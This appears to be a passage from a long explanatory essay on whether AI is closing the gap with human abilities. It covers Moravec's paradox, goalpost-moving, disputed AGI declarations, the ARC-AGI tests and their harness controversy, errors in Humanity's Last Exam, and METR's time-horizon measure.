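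The actual order of events fits Moravec's picture less well. Chess came early, as the picture suggests, with Deep Blue's win in 1997. But perception was supposed to be among the oldest and hardest human skills, and in 2015 image-recognition programs made fewer errors than a trained person at sorting photographs into a thousand categories. That was ten years before any program won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Fluent conversation, which is at least part of social interaction, also came before gold-medal mathematics. Theorem proving, which Moravec put in the foothills next to chess, ranges in difficulty from exercises that programs could do in the 1950s to the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved 29 years after Deep Blue.

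Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that the paradox predicts anything. He thinks it describes what AI researchers find worth working on. They have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, so difficulty for people and difficulty for machines will seem inversely related even if they are unrelated.

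Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* defends a narrower version of the paradox. It argues that the brain must have better algorithms than current AI systems for some tasks, because the systems use much more data and would otherwise already be superhuman. But the brain doesn't have better algorithms for everything. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them reasonably well, which no person can do. On this reading, the paradox helps to identify the tasks for which evolution has highly optimised both the brain's algorithms and the relevant parts of the body, such as the eyes.

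That version fits the record better than the original does. The old skills that machines acquired early, such as recognising objects in photographs, didn't require a body, and developers could collect millions of examples of them. Machines still lack most of the skills that need hands. Robots still fail at most household tasks, which is roughly what one would expect from Moravec's picture 22 years before machines are due to match all human abilities.

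## Do people move the goalposts when a machine succeeds?

Many people once treated chess as a fair sample of thinking. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, chess suddenly mattered much less in discussions of intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. In the Turing test, judges chat by text and try to tell a machine from a person. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed this test in 2025, and the result received little news coverage, according to the same article.

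AI enthusiasts accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, or changing the standard for success after a machine has met it. In *We're Not Ready For the Aliens to Come*, Romero (2024) describes their usual complaint that when a machine does X, sceptics say this is not enough because it can't do Y, even though X is what they asked for last time.

The complaint that people move the goalposts is fair only when the same person makes both the old demand and the new one. If one philosopher said in 1965 that no machine would play good chess, and another says in 2026 that no machine could run a restaurant kitchen, neither has moved the goalposts. L, the list of abilities that people say machines lack, combines everyone's claims, so it can change completely without anybody changing their mind.

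### Tesler's remark and its misquotation

The best-known statement of the AI effect comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, in about 1970. People usually quote him as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler wrote in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe only humans have, so they have to call whatever a machine or an animal can do something other than intelligence.

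Tesler's own wording is about what people count as intelligence, while the misquotation is about which programs they call AI. People can stop calling a program AI without changing their view of intelligence. Pamela McCorduck described both changes in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI research. She noted that once a program solves a problem, people stop counting that as evidence of intelligence. She also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorbed the AI programs that worked, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. As a result, AI research can look as if it is failing even when it produces programs that work.

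Whether people call a program AI depends a good deal on how useful the label is. Reading printed text and transcribing speech were central problems in AI research before they became ordinary engineering. During the lean periods known as AI winters, some researchers avoided the term because it had a bad reputation. Companies now apply it to almost anything they sell. These changes in labeling don't affect H, the set of tasks that people still do better. If a phone transcribes speech as well as a typist, that gap has closed, whatever the phone's maker calls the software.

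Turing had already suggested why people might change what they count as intelligence. In a 1948 report he called intelligence an "emotional concept", and wrote that people have little temptation to imagine it in something whose behaviour they can explain and predict. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that this is partly why he later wanted average people, not experts on machines, as the judges in his test. He expected experts to explain a machine's success away. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly said that people who understand how a system works tend to call it just computation.

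If Turing and Brooks are right, people should be slower to dismiss language models than they were to dismiss chess programs, because nobody can yet explain in detail how a language model produces its answers. But many people still dismiss language models as "just" predicting the next word.

### What the experiments found

In 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies with 5,111 participants that tested a version of the AI effect. They got the idea when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people discussing the news seemed defensive and steered the conversation towards what AI still couldn't do.

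*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study by Santoro and Monin, who asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each of 20 human attributes. The researchers thought people share ten of these with AI, including using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. They considered the other ten distinctively human, including having beliefs, desires, relationships and a sense of humour, being moral, and feeling love. Respondents put humans slightly ahead on the shared attributes and far ahead on the distinctive ones.

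In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the "Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did. Further studies considered whether the cause was thinking of something nonhuman as humanlike, or participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In one of these studies, just mentioning that AI was advancing produced the same result.

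Santoro and Monin had also predicted that reading about AI's progress would make people play down the attributes humans share with AI, but participants who read about it did not rate logic as any less central to human nature. They gave more weight to other abilities instead. This does not fit well with Tesler's version of the AI effect, which says that people stop counting an ability once a machine has it.

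The studies also measured what participants considered essential to being human, which is a different question from what counts as intelligence, so they are better evidence for a "human of the gaps" than for moved goalposts. The researchers supplied the list of attributes, so participants did not invent new ones. Humour, love and telling right from wrong were already on Turing's list in 1950, decades before modern chatbots.

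Monin calls the effect a "bump", and a reliable bump in an average rating can be small. People gave their ratings soon after reading, so the effect may not last. To test goalpost-moving directly, researchers would ask people what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, wait until a machine did it, and then ask the same people again.

Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became widely known. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by AI's advances. Later experiments have looked at related questions but not exactly that one. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a preregistered study, 975 people rated 26 entities, some of them AI systems. They rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock, so feelings still seemed distinctively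 human to people who had heard of ChatGPT. They were more willing to say that an AI system can do right or wrong, and among the AI systems they rated a self-driving Tesla highest on this. People may therefore stop seeing "being moral", which was on Santoro and Monin's list of distinctively human traits, as distinctively human.

*AI-induced dehumanization* (2024) found that people can also react in the opposite way. Participants who saw AI systems with social and emotional abilities thought the systems had more of a mind, and then judged actual people to be less human. The London School of Economics reports that people who had seen robots dance were more likely to support replacing workers' meals with shakes. When the robots had extreme abilities that no human has, the effect reversed and people seemed more human. Santoro and Monin's readers reacted more like the people who saw the robots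 with extreme abilities. If they did so because AI seemed alien, the AI effect could weaken or even reverse as chatbots come to seem warmer.

### When it is fair to change the test

People should sometimes change a test after a machine passes it. GPT-4, for example, scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. The exam is a proxy for the ability to practise law, which is harder to measure. It works for people, whose abilities tend to go together, but less well for AI systems, whose abilities are uneven.

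An intelligent system would pass the test, and this system passed, but it doesn't follow that this system is intelligent. An unintelligent system might have passed in some other way. Passing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely that other way was. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a system has the ability in question. Let a be its chance of passing if it has the ability, and b its chance if it doesn't. After a pass, the probability that it has the ability is

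pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of having an ability before it is tested (p), that a system with the ability passes the test 90% of the time (a), and that everyone believes a system without it passes 1% of the time (b). A pass then raises the probability that the system has the ability from 10% to 91%. If people later learn that the system used a shortcut that works 60% of the time without the ability, the same pass raises the probability only to 14%. Anyone who becomes less impressed for this reason has learned that the test was worse than they thought.

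People had a reason to be unimpressed when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. ELIZA, a program from 1966 that mostly turned users' statements back into questions, had convinced some of them that it understood. So it was clear decades before GPT-4.5 that even a very simple program could seem intelligent in conversation.

The trouble is that a critic can revise b upwards after every success, by supposing that there must have been a trick. Three questions help to tell an honest revision from an evasion:

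1. Did the critic state the new standard before the machine met the old one?
2. Does the objection predict failures on other tasks? If a system used a shortcut, it should fail where the shortcut doesn't work.
3. Would the critic accept some result as decisive?

Nobody foresees every shortcut a machine might take, so a critic can fairly object to one after the fact. But the objection should then lead to accurate predictions. A critic who can't name any result that would settle the matter isn't really proposing a test.

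### "Chess is only search"

After Deep Blue won at chess, a common response was that the program had only searched through possible moves. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a version of this response, that tasks like chess were solved by "brute force rather than general cognition".

Few of the well-known critics had set this standard beforehand. Given their earlier forecasts, neither Dreyfus nor Hofstadter could claim in 1997 to have always thought a machine could become chess champion by searching.

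The objection that Deep Blue won by searching holds up much better when judged by its predictions. It implied that Deep Blue would be useless at anything other than chess, which was true. It also implied that the same approach would struggle in games with too many possible moves to search, and Go programs stayed far below the best players for almost two more decades. So people were right to deny that Deep Blue's win showed broad intelligence.

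Some objectors would accept a particular result as decisive, but others may not accept any. Someone who said that chess was only search but that Go needed intuition had made winning at Go the test, and AlphaGo passed it in 2016. Someone who then said that Go was only search plus pattern recognition may have had no further test in mind. People can dismiss any mechanism this way once somebody has described it. Yet if neuroscientists explained exactly how grandmasters choose their moves, nobody would conclude that the grandmasters hadn't been thinking. Monin kept hearing that each new advance was "just mimicry and pattern matching", and he points out that people learn by imitation too.

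### A critic with a deadline

People often accuse the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, of moving the goalposts. Romero thinks this accusation is sometimes unfair, because the systems of 2024 could do so little reliably.

Marcus has also put his standards in writing. On 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress, announced a bet on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film and knowing when to laugh, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Others are much harder, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre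 discovery with little or no human help.

The bet does well on all three questions. Marcus drew the tasks from lists he had published in 2023 and 2024, and he predicts failures across very different kinds of work. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, and they agreed to choose the judges together. Marcus has made shorter forecasts too, and by his own count 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct. One was that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. Some of the others, such as his prediction that AI agents would be unreliable, are much easier for a forecaster to score generously. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores forecasts by many people, includes some bad misses by optimists. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025,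 which was marked as mostly false.

The bet's term "Oscar-calibre" is nearly as vague as Herbert Simon's prediction of music that critics would admire, and the judges have broad discretion. The bet also sets a high bar. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need experts, and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". A system that matched ordinary adults and experts would complete only six tasks and lose the bet.

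The consultancy Forrester makes a similar criticism in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It accuses Marcus of helping to write a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on a well-educated adult, then shifting the debate to the ten harder tasks. But that definition came out in October 2025, ten months after the bet. Marcus has confusingly endorsed two standards, but he didn't invent the harder one when a machine came close to the easier one.

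In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. He also called Astra impressive, and predicted that it would do best where a computer can check the answers and have many problems with open-ended work. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see the model build symbolic models of the world. He had said for nearly a decade that AI would need to do this, so he didn't make up the argument afterwards. gleem discusses the post in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a thread on a physics forum. Still, a critic who takes a machine's failures as proof that its method is wrong, and its successes as proof that it has adopted his own, would be very hard to refute without a clear account of how the machine works.

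One of the ten tasks is to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and an AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Within days of Marcus's post, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had done this for its Navier–Stokes proof. A single proof doesn't meet the requirement, but AI now looks much more likely to complete this task before the deadline than it did when Marcus made the bet.

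### Declaring success early

People can also move the goalposts towards the machine. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at a press briefing for Astra on 3 September 2026. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said either Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote that AGI had arrived.

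AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both had a definition available. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reports that Huang had said in March that AGI meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company. An analyst told Roytburg that Astra might be able to do that in theory, but it remains hypothetical until someone builds such a company with an AI model.

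Declaring AGI used to have contractual consequences for OpenAI. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI, and a panel of experts had to verify the declaration. By September 2026, Brockman said, the term was no longer a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* takes these remarks from a report of the briefing. In it, Siegler concludes that AGI had become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Siegler found the declaration disappointingly flippant, and thought it undercut OpenAI's work and would not help with the growing backlash against AI.

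Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, collected replies from researchers. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that no definition of AGI was stable enough to support the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was sure people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, but his standard is odd. AI abilities are so uneven that a system could outperform people at nearly every job and still fail some child's puzzle.

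The economist Basil Halperin suggested to Roytburg that people look at interest rates. He argued that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth by several percentage points, real interest rates should rise by about as much, and Astra's release hardly moved them. But interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors could be wrong about what Astra can do.

Whether AGI has arrived depends very much on whose standard one picks:

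| Standard for AGI | Stated | Met by September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | 2018 | Nobody has shown it |
| Can do things beyond its direct training (Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig) | 2023 | Yes, since the models of 2023 |
| Does at least eight of ten set tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | December 2024 | No, according to Marcus |
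| Learns new skills, collaborates and builds tools (Forrester) | August 2025 | Yes, barely, according to Forrester |
| Matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | October 2025 | No, according to Halperin |
| Can create a billion-dollar company (Huang) | March 2026 | No known case |

Unlike Brockman and Huang, Forrester published its criteria for AGI a year before declaring them met. That makes its claim honest, but a standard set in advance can still be too low. Forrester's first stage of AGI only has to work within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is a strange use of the word "general". Forrester also counts Astra as able to teach itself, while conceding that Astra loses whatever it learns when the session ends.

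Other people have raised the standard for AGI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious. Agüera y Arcas thinks generality is separate from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who championed AGI when the idea was unfashionable, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point."

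## What happened to the tests built to show what humans can do and AI cannot?

The AI researcher François Chollet designs tests that ordinary people can pass but AI systems fail. He published the first, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC Prize, a foundation he later co-founded, has released two harder versions. The foundation says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence. AI systems have now matched people on all three versions, although on the third, whether they do depends on the harness, the software around the model.

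### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy skill. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a system can become superb at chess and remain unable to learn anything else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his formula is

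intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)].

Suppose two people become equally good at a new card game, one after 10 hands and the other after 10,000. The first learned far more efficiently. Deep Blue would do badly on a measure of learning efficiency because its builders supplied nearly all of its chess knowledge.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a real system, so Chollet made puzzles as a practical substitute. He wanted tasks that no system could have practised and that require very little knowledge. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

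### Puzzles with hidden rules

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one easy puzzle, the rule is to add one cell to each shape to make it a square. People average about 30 seconds per puzzle.

Language models scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although models had grown enormously. Then in December 2024, about five years after the test's release, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The target for the foundation's grand prize was 85%.

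ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, and solvers often have to apply several in order. People need about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24%. Contestants had to run their systems on limited hardware, though, and the leading commercial models were improving faster. By 25 December, nine months after the launch, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In comparison, 62% of recorded human attempts succeeded.

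The contestants caught up a year later. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. A model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

Some of this progress may not be what Chollet wanted to measure. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could get around the first two versions. A model writes new puzzles of the same kind, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. By the time it takes the real test, the puzzles are almost entirely familiar. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. One clue came from Google's Gemini 3. The puzzles encode colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning used the right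 colour for each number although it had not been given the code.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

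ARC Prize published only 25 of the games so that practice would be less useful. The 110 private ones are harder and mostly work in different ways.

ARC Prize set the human baseline at a testing centre in San Francisco, where 486 members of the public tried candidate games. Each received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per game finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two people finished.

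ARC Prize therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true but easy to misread, because many people who try a game don't finish it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt on the public games, which are the easier ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. In total, the list shows 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%.

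The score depends on how many actions an AI system takes, as well as on whether it finishes. Let a be the number of actions the system takes on a level, and h the median number among the people who completed that level. The system's score for the level is

(h/a)².

If the human median is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Official runs stop at five times the human median. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between them. Later levels also carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A system that completes three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

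People who never completed a level don't affect h, so a score of 100% means matching the median person among those who succeeded, which is better than the median person who played. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The baseline h was originally the second-best player's count. ARC Prize switched to the median in April 2026 because one lucky early choice could decide the best human scores. The change made the test a little easier after its release, but at the time it raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

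### From 0.5% to 100%

At launch, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Completing only the first level of a five-level game at human pace earns 6.7%, so these models were mostly failing that level or completing it very slowly.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to find out why GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. The models often noticed what a key did but not what it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Sometimes they won a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to push shapes and match them to targets, and it never recovered.

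These failures fit Chollet's theory well. The models knew a lot about video games, which seems to have made it harder for them to learn a new one.

Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), an essay from that month, cited Sol's score as an example of language models' weakness at spatial reasoning, which it called "one of the biggest gaps compared to how humans develop". It also noted that models were making progress. About two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features.

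The table gives scores on private games. The recent ones come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
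| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

Only some of the strongest models have made this jump. Many smaller and open models, including several that do well on ARC-AGI-2, still score below 10% on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 57.5% and 0.42%. For these models, skill at the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles evidently didn't carry over to the ARC-AGI-3 games, at least under ARC Prize's test conditions.

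Open models do far better with software designed for the task. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that ran an open model on one graphics card and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The system tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody has yet claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

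### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize originally wanted to test models with almost no harness. Each turn, the model received the game's state and a short prompt and replied with a move, and its reply stayed visible on the next turn. The foundation worried that a clever harness can contain a lot of human help. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. To show how little a score on the public games could mean, the foundation released a harness that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

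In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had achieved near-perfect scores on the benchmark's public games. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The engineering is impressive, but much of the strategy came from the engineers rather than the models.

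OpenAI objected instead that the official software discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest part as well. OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history so that less of it is lost. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

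Chollet mostly accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided developers report the settings and the cost. The article's headline comparison is weaker, because Sol scored 38.3% on the public games while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder private ones.

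ARC Prize has since decided to publish scores from both the standard harness and the provider's harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. Scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the provider's harness, which also cost less to run at every level.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one. Constantin also criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two models had different harnesses. Both points are right, but the title overstates the harness's role, since the model made a very large difference with either harness. With the same two features, retained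 reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% on easier games. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because the people at the testing centre could remember their thoughts from one click to the next. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all work under the same conditions. It also tests a useful ability, since a model has to decide which of its conclusions are worth writing down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where the highest score so far is 81.2%.

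### Fewer moves than people

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating humans from AI, since even a system that could finish the games might need much more trial and error than a person. With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes the best models as close to all-or-nothing, because once they understand how a game works, they play it with about as few actions as people do.

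Astra's notes partly show how it managed this. It invented a shorthand for where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. Gary Marcus took this behaviour as a vindication of his views.

The comparison of actions somewhat favours the machine, because people earned bonuses for finishing games and got nothing extra for saving moves. Many of them probably clicked around to see what would happen. Astra cost much more than they did. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

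Chollet's formula also counts everything a learner brings to the task. Astra brought an enormous amount of training, while people bring a childhood and a long evolutionary history, and nobody knows how to measure the two on the same scale. So ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra needs no more experience of a new game than people do, but it can't show that Astra learns as efficiently as people by Chollet's formula.

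High scores may also reflect practice. Keeping games private prevents a developer from training on the answers, but not from training on thousands of similar games. In the comments on *Current Limitations of LLMs*, one reader argued that laboratories work on any famous benchmark until models pass it, after which it no longer indicates wider ability. As evidence, the reader said that models had done badly again on each new version of ARC-AGI. Sol fits this description, since it scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month, although the harness caused part of that drop. The essay's author replied that if laboratories can produce any ability they choose by working on it for a year, that is important in itself.

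They could both be right. Targeted work would close the gaps that people have built tests for, but not the ones nobody has measured. A good check would be to give Astra and its successors unfamiliar games in a format no laboratory had seen.

### What the makers concluded

Chollet had been a prominent sceptic about language models. In a June 2024 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn attention away from everything else. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's results on his own test, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

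ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but did not call it AGI. It said it had made clear at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people do has neither. The March paper had also called the remaining gap a moving target that would need new versions of the test, so ARC Prize is not changing its standard after the fact by replacing a beaten one.

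The designers build each version around something AI can't yet do, so a low score on the newest one doesn't show that the overall gap has grown. How long each version lasts is more informative. The first lasted about five years before a system passed the average human attempt, and the second lasted about nine months. The third lasted a little over five months with the provider's harness but is still unbeaten with the standard harness.

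ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will concern the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. Many ordinary people might also do poorly at such tasks, in which case the new test would compare AI with a much smaller group of humans than the first three versions did.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was too hard for ordinary people from the start. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025, when leading models were already scoring around 90% on popular academic tests. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for difficult questions with short, definite answers. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and researchers, supplied the 2,500 questions in the final version. About two-fifths are on mathematics, and one of the others asks how many paired tendons a small bone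 near a hummingbird's tail supports.

Humanity's Last Exam included only questions that leading models had already failed, so low scores at launch were practically guaranteed. GPT-4o scored about 3%, and no model reached 10%. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The exam's makers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. That forecast was a little early for models working without tools but otherwise good. They also said that a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own or was an AGI.

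No single person could answer more than a small fraction of these questions unaided. The exam compares a model with about 1,000 specialists, each answering questions from their own field. A model that scores 57% almost certainly answers more of them correctly than any one person could, but is still well behind the specialists as a group.

The exam's answer key also contains mistakes. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence contradicts the official answers to 29% of them. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, each of which lasted less than a thousandth of a second, and theorists expect that in bulk it would be a solid. The exam's makers later did their own review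 and estimated the error rate in these subjects at about 18%.

The way the organisers chose questions helps explain the errors. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 80% of the rest. Out of every 100 questions, models then fail about 19 of the 95 sound ones and nearly all of the 5 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. If the organisers keep only the questions that models fail, about 21% of those (5 in 24) are faulty. Reviewers could have removed many of the faulty questions, but their instructions didn't require them to fully check an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

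In a subject where 18% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%. A model that scored 95% would probably have seen the official answers beforehand.

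## How fast is the gap closing, and can its speed be measured?

Scores on tests such as ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam are a poor measure of how fast the gap is closing, because leading models soon score near the maximum. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, which has no fixed maximum. It defines a task's length as the time skilled people need to complete it, so a task that takes a programmer an hour is a one-hour task even if a model finishes it in two minutes.

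A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's chart of time horizons is probably the best-known picture of AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the test behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### From human hours to a time horizon

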